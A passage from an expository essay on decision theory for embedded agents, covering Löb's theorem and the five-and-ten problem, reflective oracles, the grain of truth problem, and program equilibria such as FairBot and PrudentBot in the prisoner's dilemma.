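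It also seems to fail in a problem called Troll Bridge, whatever the timing. A troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it as one of the random experiments it makes to learn, but crossing deliberately is safe. Demski uses Löb's theorem, a result in logic, to sketch a proof that the agent nevertheless comes to believe that crossing is bad and stops crossing except in experiments. Making the short run shorter only delays this, because the run has to keep growing for its prices to improve, and it eventually becomes long enough to find the proof.

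### No neutral rule for what to ignore

Martín Soto objects that no rule independent of an agent's prior beliefs can settle which information its actions should depend on. In a bargaining game that illustrates this, two players each demand a share of $100, and both get nothing if their demands total more than $100. A firm player always demands $60, while a flexible one demands whatever the other player's demand leaves. Some opponents are stubborn and demand $60 from everyone. Others are opportunists, who demand $60 from flexible players but only $40 from firm ones.

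| Policy | Against a stubborn opponent | Against an opportunist |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | $0 | $60 |
| Flexible | $40 | $40 |

If r is the probability of meeting an opportunist, the firm policy averages 60r, so it is better when r is above two thirds. The player has to choose a policy before looking at the opponent, since an opportunist takes advantage of anyone who looks first. Two players who start with r = 0.9 will both be firm and get nothing. They might have avoided this by learning about each other, but given their priors, each expected to do better by not letting that knowledge affect its demands.

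Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that updateless agents have no reason to refuse information, because they respond to it as their earlier selves would have wanted. Soto agrees, but thinks the difficulty is in deciding how to respond, which depends on the prior. He has seen no convincing argument that highly intelligent agents would arrive at compatible priors.

### The effects of being run

Payoffs can also depend on code when there is no forecast. In *Functional Side Effects*, Scott Garrabrant imagines two programs that each simulate you for an hour and then output 0. One tortures the simulated you, and the other is written to give the simulated you as good a time as possible. They compute the same function, yet most people would care which one somebody runs, even if they never found out which it was.

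Garrabrant borrowed the term "side effect" from programming, where it means a change that a function makes besides returning its value, and came to regret the choice after readers complained. One reader also argued that the simulation is an output. A modeller can list every event inside the computer as part of the program's output, and the two programs then compute different functions. But the function's table then contains the whole computation, so the function view no longer leaves out how the answer is computed.

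Garrabrant applies the idea to Dai's two copies, who must output different letters. By choosing a whole mapping, a copy running UDT1.1 acts as if it controlled both outputs. He would rather have a copy choose only its own output and treat the other copy's output as a side effect of how it made that choice. This matters when the copies want different things. If copy 1 dies when the letters match and copy 2 dies when they differ, he would choose at random so that the other copy couldn't take advantage of him. A defender of UDT1.1 replied that the agent chooses the mapping before it looks at its number, and so before it has any reason to take sides. The two eventually agreed that the theory works if "input" means only information the agent hasn't yet processed, and everything else counts as part of its code.

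### Which function does a machine compute?

Functional decision theory has its own problem with determining which function a machine computes. Yudkowsky and Soares explain the link between an agent and its predictor by comparing them to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which both give 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, whatever their design, because they compute the same function. The philosopher William MacAskill has objected that the physical facts don't settle which function a machine computes.

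A simple circuit shows why. It has three inputs, and its output voltage is high if at least one input is high. If a high voltage stands for 1, the output is 1 when any input is 1. If a low voltage stands for 1, the output is 1 only when all three inputs are. In the fire-alarm example these are two different policies, and the same piece of hardware implements either. (A majority circuit computes majority voting on both readings.)

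There is a good reply to this objection in the alarm's case. The detectors send a high voltage when there is smoke, and the siren sounds when it receives one, so the wiring determines what a high voltage means. Similarly, if a predictor keeps notes on paper, the note that leads her to fill the box is the one that means taking one box. But the wiring doesn't determine how similar two machines must be to count as computing the same function. If a predictor's model of you is wrong about one problem in a hundred, it computes a different function from yours, and on a strict reading of "the same function" there would be no link between you. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that errors weaken the link without removing it. This is surely right about calculators, but they have no general rule for how much the link weakens.

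Wolfgang Schwarz raises a related difficulty. To evaluate an option, the agent has to suppose that its decision function outputs that option, and for every option but one this is mathematically false, like supposing that 6,288 + 1,048 is 7,337. Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to calculate the probabilities of outcomes under such a supposition. Schwarz wonders why they don't have the agent suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem" instead. This isn't impossible, because some possible agents do choose A. It also doesn't require identifying the function that the agent's brain computes, although one still has to work out what the predictor would have done with an agent of that kind.

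### Programs as the objects of choice

In 2006, the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern built a decision theory in which acts are programs, written as text such as "if the test is positive, operate; otherwise, wait". In the usual theory, an act is a function from states of the world to outcomes, so someone has to list the states and outcomes first. Blume, Easley and Halpern point out that most interesting problems don't come with such a list. They prove that if a person's preferences among programs satisfy certain axioms, the person prefers whichever program has the higher expected utility, for some set of states and outcomes, some probabilities and utilities, and some way of reading each program as a function from states to outcomes. The states and outcomes are therefore subjective, as the probabilities are.

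This leaves room for framing effects, in which people respond differently to two descriptions of the same thing. Consider two bets on an operation:

- If at least 90 of the next 100 patients survive, win $100.
- If at most 10 of the next 100 patients die, win $100.

Anyone choosing between functions has to be indifferent, because the bets pay out in exactly the same circumstances. Someone who prefers the survival bet can still satisfy the axioms if the theory doesn't require her to see that the two conditions are equivalent. She might assign probability 0.6 to a state in which both conditions hold, 0.1 to one in which only the survival condition holds, and 0.3 to one in which neither does. If her utility is the amount she wins, the survival bet is worth 70 to her and the other 60. The state with probability 0.1 is impossible, but it represents her failure to connect the two descriptions.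 Including it turns her preference between two texts into a preference between two functions.

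## Policies that refer to themselves and to each other

When several agents share an environment, the best policy for each may depend on the policies of the others. A model can represent this by letting policies take other policies as input, so that an agent could, for example, cooperate with exactly those agents that would cooperate with it. If policies are functions, no set of policies can include every possible way of responding to the policies in that set. Programs avoid this problem, but some of them then never halt.

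### More functions than policies

Suppose there are three policies, and each one either cooperates or defects against each of the three, including itself. There are 2^3 = 8 ways to respond to three possible opponents, so no policy responds in at least five of those ways. Adding five policies for the missing responses makes eight possible opponents, and there are 2^8 = 256 ways to respond to eight opponents.

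Georg Cantor's diagonal argument shows that an infinite set of policies has the same problem. Let X be any set of policies, and let f(x)(y) be the response of policy x to policy y, with 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. Define a new function g by

g(x) = 1 − f(x)(x).

The function g responds to each policy with the opposite of that policy's response to itself. If some policy i in X responded as g does, then f(i)(i) would equal g(i), which is 1 − f(i)(i). Neither 0 nor 1 equals one minus itself, so X contains no such policy.

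In 1969 the mathematician William Lawvere generalized the argument by replacing "one minus" with any map h from responses to responses. If X had a policy for every function from X to responses, one of them, i, would respond as g(x) = h(f(x)(x)) does. Then

g(i) = h(f(i)(i)) = h(g(i)),

so g(i) is a fixed point of h, a value that h leaves unchanged. Swapping 0 and 1 has no fixed point, which gives Cantor's result. But if responses are probabilities, "one minus" does have a fixed point, at ½. In fact every continuous map from the interval [0,1] to itself has one, so Lawvere's argument leads to no contradiction when responses are probabilities and all the functions are continuous.

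### Programs that use their own text

A program can take any text as input, including its own. Number the programs, and let DIAGONAL be the program that takes a number n, runs program n on input n, and adds 1 to the result. Let d be DIAGONAL's own number. On input d, DIAGONAL starts by running itself on d, and that copy does the same. It never halts, because its output would have to be one more than itself. The diagonal argument therefore produces a program that gives no answer on some input, whereas for Cantor it produced a function without a program. Sam Eisenstat (2017), in *Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem*, recalls that Kurt Gödel considered this outcome "a kind of miracle". It depends on including programs that don't halt. No program can list exactly the computable functions that always give an answer, because adding 1 along the diagonal of the list would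 give another such function.

A program can also work out its own text without receiving it as input. Kleene's recursion theorem states that for any program q with two inputs, there is a program p such that running p on y has the same result as running q on (p, y), for every y. A programmer can therefore write q as if its first input were the finished program's own text. The proof constructs p in three steps:

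1. For any program a, let s(a) be the program that takes an input y and runs a on (a, y).
2. Let r be the program that takes (a, y) and runs q on (s(a), y).
3. Let p be s(r).

On input y, p runs r on (r, y). That runs q on (s(r), y), and s(r) is p.

Two programs can have access to each other's texts in the same way. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, consider what happens when such programs play matching pennies. Each player shows heads or tails, and the first player wins if the coins match, while the second wins if they differ. The obvious programs are:

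- MATCH: run DIFFER, and show the same side.
- DIFFER: run MATCH, and show the opposite side.

MATCH starts by simulating DIFFER, which starts by simulating MATCH, and so on. Each copy waits for the next to finish, so none of them ever shows a coin. A faster computer doesn't help, because the chain never ends. A halting oracle doesn't solve the problem either, because a program with one can predict ordinary programs but can't in general predict others that use the oracle.

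Matching pennies has no pair of definite choices in which both players predict correctly and both win, so it isn't surprising that the programs fail to find one. But two copying programs also fail when consistent answers exist. If each player runs the other and shows the same side, both could show heads or both could show tails, and still neither program finishes. (Some programs get round this by proving things about the opponent, as FairBot does, or by occasionally acting without a simulation.)

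### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that reasons about its own output by proof, with a limit on how long it searches, will at least finish. The difficulty is that it may prove something true but useless about the action it doesn't take. This follows from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. In the version for Peano arithmetic (PA), the theorem is:

If PA proves "if PA proves P, then P", then PA proves P.

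By Löb's theorem, if PA proves "if PA proves P, then P", then PA proves P. PA can therefore prove that its own proofs of a statement are reliable only if it can prove the statement anyway. The proof uses a sentence C that is equivalent to "if PA proves C, then P". Such a sentence exists because logic has its own version of Kleene's theorem. If PA proves C, it also proves that it proves C, since checking a proof is mechanical, and the two together let it prove P. PA can formalize this reasoning, so it proves "if PA proves C, then PA proves P". Combining this with the assumption that PA proves "if PA proves P, then P" gives "if PA proves C, then P", which is equivalent to C. PA therefore proves C, and so it proves P.

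In the five-and-ten problem, an agent has to choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. *Embedded Agency* describes a program that has its own text and the text of this little world. For a long but limited time, it searches for a proof that taking the five yields x and taking the ten yields y, with x greater than y. If it finds one it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. This looks like a cautious design, but let S be the statement "if the program takes the five, it gets $5, and if it takes the ten, it gets $0":

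1. Suppose PA proves S.
2. The program finds the proof and takes the five, so it gets $5. The first half of S is true.
3. The program doesn't take the ten. In logic, an "if … then" statement with a false first part is true, so the second half of S is true as well.
4. PA can follow steps 1 to 3, so it proves "if PA proves S, then S".
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S. The program finds the proof and takes the five.

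(The search has to be long enough to reach the proof, and the full argument needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length.)

The program has made no logical error, since S is true. But it hasn't compared the two bills, since the part of S about the ten is true only because the program doesn't take the ten. One repair is to have the program "play chicken". Before anything else, it searches even longer for a proof that it won't take some action, and takes that action if it finds one. PA easily proves that taking the ten yields $10, so a proof of S would lead to a proof that the program doesn't take the ten. The program would then take the ten, and PA would have proved something false. So if PA is sound, the program won't find a proof of S.

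Jessica Taylor looks for a more general solution in *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*. If a program outputs "five", a world in which the same program outputs "ten" is logically impossible, and reasoning about that world eventually reaches a contradiction. Taylor's first proposal, counterfactual nonrealism, is that there is no fact about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. While deciding, the agent is uncertain what it will do and believes that it controls the outcome. It only needs to consider what follows if it takes each action. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is a different claim from "if Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have", as noted in the discussion below *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*. Counterfactual nonrealism probably still requires playing chicken, which causes problems in Troll Bridge.

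Under Taylor's other proposal, policy-dependent source code, an agent that took the ten would have had a different program. That world is consistent and the agent gets $10 in it, so the agent takes the ten. The proposal resembles Schwarz's suggestion that agents should suppose they are a certain kind of agent. One objection is that it moves the contradiction further back, since the programmers' reasons for writing the code would have led them to write the same code. The proposal also doesn't specify which other program the agent would have had. In the limited predictor problem, for example, a program that takes one box gets $1,000,000 if it is fast and nothing if it is slow. The smallest change would be to alter only the program's output in the situation at hand.

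### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein and colleagues give programs another way to predict each other. Their programs can flip coins and can also consult a reflective oracle. A query consists of a program M, which may itself consult the oracle, and a fraction p, and asks whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. For a program that always halts and outputs 0 or 1, the rules are:

- If the probability is greater than p, the oracle answers 1.
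- If the probability is less than p, the oracle answers 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any fixed probability of answering 1.

The oracle avoids contradictions because it can randomize. Suppose the program LIAR queries the oracle on whether LIAR outputs 1 with probability greater than 0.5, then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answered 1, LIAR would always output 0, and if it always answered 0, LIAR would always output 1, so either answer would be wrong. The oracle is consistent only if it answers 1 half the time, which makes LIAR's probability of outputting 1 exactly 0.5. If the threshold in the query were 0.3 instead, the oracle would have to answer 1 with probability 0.7.

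The definition also covers programs that may not halt. If a program outputs 1 with probability 0.4, outputs 0 with probability 0.3 and otherwise runs forever, the oracle treats it as outputting 1 with some probability between 0.4 and 0.7.

It isn't obvious that any oracle can satisfy these rules for every program at once, since its answers affect the programs it answers questions about. To prove that one exists, Fallenstein and colleagues consider tables that assign a number from 0 to 1 to every query (the probability of answering 1) and to every program (the probability of outputting 1). They define which tables are acceptable revisions of a given table:

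- The new number for a query about M and p is 1 if the old table puts M's probability above p, and 0 if it puts it below p. If the two are equal, any number from 0 to 1 will do.
- The new number for a program comes from working out one step of its computation. If the step is a coin flip, the new number averages the old numbers for the two programs that could result. If the step is an oracle call, the average uses the old table's probabilities for the answers.

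A table that is an acceptable revision of itself gives a reflective oracle. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a table exists. The theorem requires that every table have an acceptable revision, that any mixture of two acceptable revisions also be acceptable, and that acceptability be preserved under limits. An oracle that could answer only with certainty would fail the mixture condition, because in the case of equality 0 and 1 would be acceptable but ½ would not.

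With an oracle, programs can play matching pennies without simulating each other. Let a and b be the probabilities that the first and second players show heads, and let winning be worth 1 and losing 0. For the first player, heads is worth b and tails 1 − b. It uses an auxiliary program that would output 1 with probability

½ × (1 + value of heads − value of tails) = b,

and asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than ½. If the answer is 1 it shows heads, and otherwise tails. The second player does the same, but for it heads is worth 1 − a and tails a, because it wins when the coins differ. The first player therefore shows heads if b is above ½ and tails if b is below it, while the second shows heads if a is below ½ and tails if a is above it. If b were above ½, a would be 1 and b would have to be 0. If b were below ½, a would be 0 and b would have to be 1. So b is ½, and by the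 same reasoning a is ½. Each program makes only one call to the oracle and then stops, and all the randomness comes from the oracle.

These probabilities are the only Nash equilibrium of the game. In general, players of this kind are in a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle's answers to their queries satisfy the rules, and every equilibrium is produced by some reflective oracle. The oracle therefore also determines which equilibrium they play. If two drivers have to pick a side of the road, both may keep left under one oracle and right under another. The players follow causal decision theory, so they would defect against an identical twin in a prisoner's dilemma.

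Kakutani's theorem doesn't provide a method for finding an oracle, but *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes an algorithm that approaches one. At stage k, the algorithm has approximate answers to the first k queries, and it checks them by running the programs in those queries for k steps. If no extension of its answers passes the check, it changes an earlier answer. It revises each answer only finitely many times at each level of precision, so the answers converge to a reflective oracle, although nobody can tell how close they are. At least one reflective oracle is therefore limit computable, so a program can't rely on an arbitrary reflective oracle to solve the halting problem. If it could, another program could use the solution to calculate the limit computable oracle's answer about itself, and then do the opposite.

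### The grain of truth problem

Players usually have to learn each other's policies. In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who play the same game repeatedly, each with a prior over the others' policies. They proved that play comes close to a Nash equilibrium if every player maximizes expected utility and gives positive probability, a "grain of truth", to the policies the others actually follow. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of policies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

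Small classes of this kind are easy to find. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, one example is the class of policies that cooperate until a fixed round or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then always defect. The class includes the policy that cooperates forever unless the opponent defects. For any prior over these policies, one of them is a best response. But Leike and colleagues point out that if the class also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, it no longer contains the best response.

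*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains why adding the missing policy doesn't help. Once player 2 considers player 1's new policy possible, player 2's beliefs change, and its best response may change too. Player 1 then has to add that response to its own list, which changes player 1's best response, and so on. The class has to contain every policy this process could require.

The set of all functions does contain them, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give every member a positive probability. The computable policies are countable, but the best response to a prior over all of them need not be computable, as AIXI illustrates. Leike and colleagues use the policies of programs that can consult one particular reflective oracle. This class is countable, and it includes every computable policy. It also contains the best responses, for two reasons:

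- A program in the class can average the predictions of all the others. Programs that may not halt would normally leave gaps in the average, but the oracle fills them.
- A program in the class can choose the best action in any environment the class can describe. It compares two actions in the same way as the players of matching pennies. Ties between actions make AIXI harder to compute than its near-optimal versions, but here they do no harm, because the oracle may pick either action and both are optimal.

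A grain of truth isn't enough if the players also have to learn what game they are in. Leike and colleagues give an example in which two players don't know they are playing matching pennies. The player who wins when the coins match repeats heads, heads, tails, while the other always shows heads, so the first player wins two thirds of the rounds. Under each player's prior, any change of behaviour would very likely lead to zero reward forever, so neither ever changes. The first player would win every round by always showing heads.

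Thompson sampling avoids this. The agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then picks again. If all the agents use Thompson sampling, then in any computable game the probability that a given agent's policy is within ε of a best response tends to 1, for every ε above 0. These policies are limit computable.

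The 2016 paper suggested that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem would also apply to its class in known repeated games, but did not prove it. Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor prove it in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. In matching pennies, players who care mainly about the current round end up showing heads about half the time, even though a player who maximizes expected utility never needs to randomize. This happens because the programs rely on the oracle to break ties, and the oracle may break them at random, so a deterministic best response exists as a function but may not belong to the class.

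Several earlier theorems had suggested that no such class was possible. John Nachbar showed that a few reasonable-looking conditions on a class contradict each other. One condition requires that for any randomized policy, the class contain a deterministic policy whose actions the randomized one matches with at least some fixed probability at every step. A diagonal argument shows that the oracle class violates this condition. The class contains a policy that at step t queries the oracle about what the t-th program would probably do and then does the opposite, so it departs from every deterministic policy in the class at some step.

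Dean Foster and Peyton Young raised a different objection. If a small random real number is added to each payoff, exact ties almost never occur, so rational players don't randomize, and in matching pennies they can't learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their countable class doesn't allow arbitrary real-valued changes, and that the oracle can adjust the players' beliefs until two actions have exactly equal values. This answers the objection mathematically, but makes the equilibrium depend on a precision no real player could have.

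All the players also have to use the same oracle, which is a more serious limitation. Two drivers with different oracles might each wrongly predict that the other would choose the same side of the road as they did. Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify, but suggest it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture. Using one oracle throughout is natural for a single agent predicting itself.

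### Agents that predict themselves and their world together

In the results above, each agent has beliefs about its environment, which may include other agents, but treats its own policy as separate. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans et al.) removes this separation. Each hypothesis is a program for a whole universe, which produces both the agent's actions and its observations. The agent averages over all these programs, giving more weight to shorter ones. The class of programs must include ones for universes that contain agents of the same kind.

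One of their solutions uses a reflective oracle. The other uses a new device, the reflective universal inductor, which answers questions about the average itself: is the probability of a given next bit, after a given history, greater than p? The average covers programs that can put such questions to the same device, and Meulemans and colleagues prove that a consistent version exists. The two devices have different advantages:

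| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of a query | any one program | the average over all programs |
| Probability that a program never answers | the oracle assigns it to 0 or 1 arbitrarily | left out of the average |
| Priors | agents can have different ones | all agents share one |
| Calls to the device | unlimited | a limited number for each action |
| Planning | over an infinite future | a finite number of steps ahead |

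An agent that predicts its own actions can treat them as evidence about what similar agents will do. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 10 if both cooperate and −5 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 20 and a lone cooperator gets −20. Suppose an agent gives probability c to the other player making the same choice, whichever choice it makes. Cooperating is then worth 10c − 20(1 − c) = 30c − 20, and defecting is worth −5c + 20(1 − c) = 20 − 25c, so the agent cooperates if c is above 8/11, or about 73%. This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, whereas Fallenstein and colleagues' players follow causal decision theory. Having an oracle therefore doesn't settle which theory an agent should use.

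The preference for short programs gives the agents a reason to expect such similarities. A universe with two agents that run the same program is simpler to describe than one with two unrelated agents, because the description can reuse the program. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, if the agents' class includes the true universe and some further conditions hold, their behaviour approaches a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is the best one given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of others. Those beliefs can still be wrong about actions the agent never takes. For example, an agent that always cooperates because it expects others to match any defection may never find out whether they would.

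### Is there a space of all agents?

Reflective oracles replace definite responses with probabilities, which Lawvere's argument does not rule out. Garrabrant (2018), in *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory*, asks whether topology could do the same without any programs or oracles. Is there a topological space X with a continuous surjection from X to [0,1]^X, the space of continuous maps from X to [0,1]? The points of X can be thought of as agents, each of which cooperates with a probability that varies continuously with the opponent. The surjection would mean that every continuous way of responding to agents belongs to some agent. The question is known as the converse Lawvere problem because Lawvere's theorem shows only that if such an X exists, every continuous map from [0,1] to itself has a fixed point, which is true in any case.

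The interval [0,1] can't be X. It is compact, so any continuous family of functions indexed by its points has a common limit on how much its members can vary over short distances, and some continuous functions exceed that limit. Commenters on Garrabrant's post used similar arguments to exclude many larger spaces.

Eisenstat shows that reflective oracles solve a version of the problem in which programs with access to the oracle replace continuous maps. Number these programs 1, 2, 3 and so on. Every function from numbers to probabilities that such a program can compute appears somewhere in the list, and a single program can compute the whole list. Ordinary programs can't do this because they can't remove the ones that never halt. Eisenstat instead converts each program into one that halts with probability 1, by this procedure:

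1. Ask the oracle whether the original program's probability of outputting 1 is above the midpoint of the interval from 0 to 1.
2. Flip a fair coin. On heads, output the oracle's answer and stop.
3. On tails, keep the half of the interval that the answer points to, and repeat with its midpoint.

If the original probability is 0.3, the answers are 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 and so on, which are the binary digits of 0.3. The procedure stops at round k with probability 2^(−k) and outputs the k-th digit, so it outputs 1 with probability ¼ + 1/32 + … = 0.3. Converting a program that already halts leaves its probabilities unchanged, so nothing is missing from the list. Eisenstat also uses the list to derive Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, that every continuous map from a solid ball to itself has a fixed point. He acknowledges that this derivation is circular, because the proof that reflective oracles exist uses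 Kakutani's theorem, which generalizes Brouwer's.

The topological problem was still open when Eisenstat wrote in 2017. Rupert McCallum later announced a positive answer in the comments on Garrabrant's post, using uncountably long bit strings, but Alex Mennen found a problem with it. The construction works only if the agents have one topology when they act and a coarser one when others respond to them. There is now a proof that the answer is negative whenever [0,1]^X has an exponential topology, meaning one in which a family of functions varies continuously exactly when it is jointly continuous in its index and the functions' input. That form of Garrabrant's problem is therefore settled as of late 2026. The proof doesn't directly cover spaces without an exponential topology, where one can still ask for a continuous map from X × X to [0,1] from which every continuous function from X to [0,1]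 can be obtained by fixing the first input.

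## Games between programs that read each other's code

Nobody can build a reflective oracle, but ordinary programs can read each other's text. In a program game, each player submits a program, which receives the other players' programs as input and outputs an action. The actions then determine the payoffs as in any other game. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, uses a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs, where the first number in each cell is yours:

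| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| You defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the players choose actions, each gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, and each player gets 1 instead of the 3 that mutual cooperation would give. If the players instead choose programs, both can submit CliqueBot, which cooperates if the opponent's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. (Kleene's recursion theorem allows a program to make this comparison.) Both then cooperate and get 3. If one player switches to any other program, the opponent's CliqueBot defects and the player who switched gets at most 1. The pair is therefore a program equilibrium, a set of programs such that no player gains by submitting a different one.

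*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces CliqueBot to 1980s papers by J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee. Moshe Tennenholtz arrived at the same idea in 2004 and introduced the term "program equilibrium". CliqueBot itself doesn't calculate expected utilities. As with bounded optimality, whoever chooses the program does the optimizing.

Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem, which is game theorists' name for a result about which payoffs equilibria can produce. It uses each player's minimax payoff, the most that player can get when the others do their best to keep it low. In the prisoner's dilemma this is 1. With some restrictions to make sure that programs halt, a program equilibrium can produce a set of payoffs exactly when two conditions hold:

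- The players could get those payoffs by each choosing an action, possibly at random and independently of the others.
- No player gets less than their minimax payoff.

To enforce such an outcome, each program checks that the others have the agreed texts, plays its part if they do, and punishes if they don't. Mutual cooperation meets both conditions, but so do some very lopsided deals. For example, if one player always cooperates and the other cooperates 60% of the time, the first averages 1.8 and the second 3.4. The theorem excludes a deal in which one always cooperates and the other always defects, because the cooperator would get 0.

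### What matching texts misses

Suppose the two players write CliqueBot independently and one types an extra space. The texts differ, so both programs defect. Filan points out in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* that the two versions strictly compute different functions, because each cooperates with a different text. But CliqueBot also defects against programs that compute the same function. Let TWIN be a program that stores a copy of CliqueBot's text and cooperates only with opponents whose text matches the copy. TWIN and CliqueBot respond identically to every opponent. However, CliqueBot gets 3 against CliqueBot and TWIN gets 0, so choosing a program to play against CliqueBot is a code-dependent problem.

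Players could agree on a longer list of acceptable texts, but somebody would have to decide in advance what belongs on it. A program can easily pass a looser test and still defect. Filan entered a tournament in which many programs searched their opponent's text for a phrase promising cooperation. Oesterheld recalls that the winner of an earlier tournament probably contained the right words but defected.

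### Proving what the opponent will do

FairBot, which began in unpublished work by Slepnev, looks for a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if there is one and defects otherwise. If PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

Barasz and colleagues use Löb's theorem to show that two FairBots cooperate with each other, although one might expect each to wait for the other forever. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

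1. The first program's code guarantees that if PA proves B, then A is true. The second program's code guarantees that if PA proves A, then B is true. PA can prove both of these facts.
2. If PA proves "A and B", it also proves A and B separately.
3. PA can therefore prove "if PA proves 'A and B', then A and B are true".
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B". Each FairBot finds its proof and cooperates.

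The argument doesn't require the programs to have the same text or even the same programming language. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) separates this step from the other requirement for an equilibrium, that no player gains by switching programs. No program can get 4 from FairBot. If a player switches to a program that defects against FairBot, the player's payoff falls from 3 to 1, because FairBot has no proof of cooperation and defects too.

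The result depends on which outcome the programs try to prove. A program could instead search for a proof that its opponent defects, defect if it finds one, and cooperate otherwise. By the same four steps, two copies of this program would both defect.

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so gets 3 when it could get 4 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. It cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot, and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, which always defects. PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. This axiom is needed to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, because an inconsistent PA would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates, and FairBot would then cooperate with it. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, and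 defects against CooperateBot.

Oesterheld told Filan that defecting against CooperateBot can be a mistake if the opponent has chosen a program at random. Suppose the opponent submits CooperateBot half the time, and otherwise submits a program that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot. PrudentBot gets 4 against the first and 1 against the second, an average of 2.5. A program that cooperated with CooperateBot and defected against the other would average 3.5.

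### When proofs have to be short

FairBot as described isn't a program, because no algorithm can decide whether any given statement has a proof. A version that can run, FairBot_k, considers only proofs of up to k characters. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved that two copies of FairBot_k cooperate whenever k is large enough. When Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two copies would do if k were very large, none initially gave a correct answer with a valid argument, and most expected both searches to find no proof and both programs to defect.

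The proof uses a version of Löb's theorem for limited proofs. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, such as "two copies of FairBot_k cooperate". Suppose PA proves the following for all k at once:

if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true.

Then, for some threshold, PA proves that p(k) is true for every k above it. How fast the limit f(k) must grow depends on how much longer a proof gets when it is turned into a proof that the proof exists. Critch expects that in practical systems it gets longer only by a constant factor, in which case f(k) only has to grow faster than the logarithm of k.

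The logarithm appears because one proof of fixed length covers every k above the threshold. Applying it to a particular k adds little more than the length of k written out, and 10^100 has only 333 binary digits. Doubling k makes the proof about one character longer but doubles the limit on the search, so the search limit eventually exceeds the length of the proof.

Critch extends the result to pairs of different programs with different limits, provided that each program allows longer proofs for opponents with longer texts. Below the threshold, the programs may defect because the proof they need is too long for their limits. The theorem doesn't give a practical value for the threshold. Trying every text of up to k characters takes time exponential in k, so a usable FairBot would need a faster way to find the proof.

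### Simulation with a chance of stopping

Proving anything about a large neural network may be impossible in practice, but one can still run it. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids the endless chain of mutual simulations by giving each program a small probability ε of acting without simulating anything. The grounded FairBot works as follows:

- With probability ε, cooperate.
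- Otherwise, run the opponent's program against this one and copy its action.

When two of these programs meet, each may simulate the other, which may simulate the first, and so on. The chain continues for at least n simulations with probability (1 − ε)^n, which tends to 0, so the programs halt with probability 1. The chain has exactly n simulations with probability ε(1 − ε)^n, and its average depth is

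(1 − ε)/ε, or about 1/ε.

If ε is 0.1, the average number of simulations is 9. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each earlier program copies the action of the one it simulated, so both players cooperate and get 3.

To check that this is an equilibrium, suppose the other player switches to a program that cooperates with probability c. The grounded FairBot then cooperates with probability d = ε + (1 − ε)c. With the payoffs above, the other player gets an average of

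1 + 3d − c = 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)c.

This increases with c when ε is below 2/3, so the best choice is always to cooperate. When ε is exactly 2/3, every choice yields 3, and when ε is higher, defecting yields more.

The chain of simulations resembles a repeated game played with tit-for-tat, where the outright cooperation is the first move. Oesterheld also converts other repeated-game strategies into programs for a single round and proves that the programs inherit properties of the strategies.

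The next table gives each program's payoff against four opponents, with ε = 0.1:

| Program | Exact copy | Reworded version of itself | CooperateBot | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Grounded FairBot | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.9 |

CliqueBot checks only whether its opponent's source code matches its own, while FairBot and PrudentBot act on what they can prove about their opponent's behaviour. If a program always cooperates, but for reasons too complicated for FairBot to prove, FairBot defects and the program gets 0. The grounded FairBot responds only to what its opponent does when run, so it treats alike any two programs that compute the same function.

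### Do the different methods work together?

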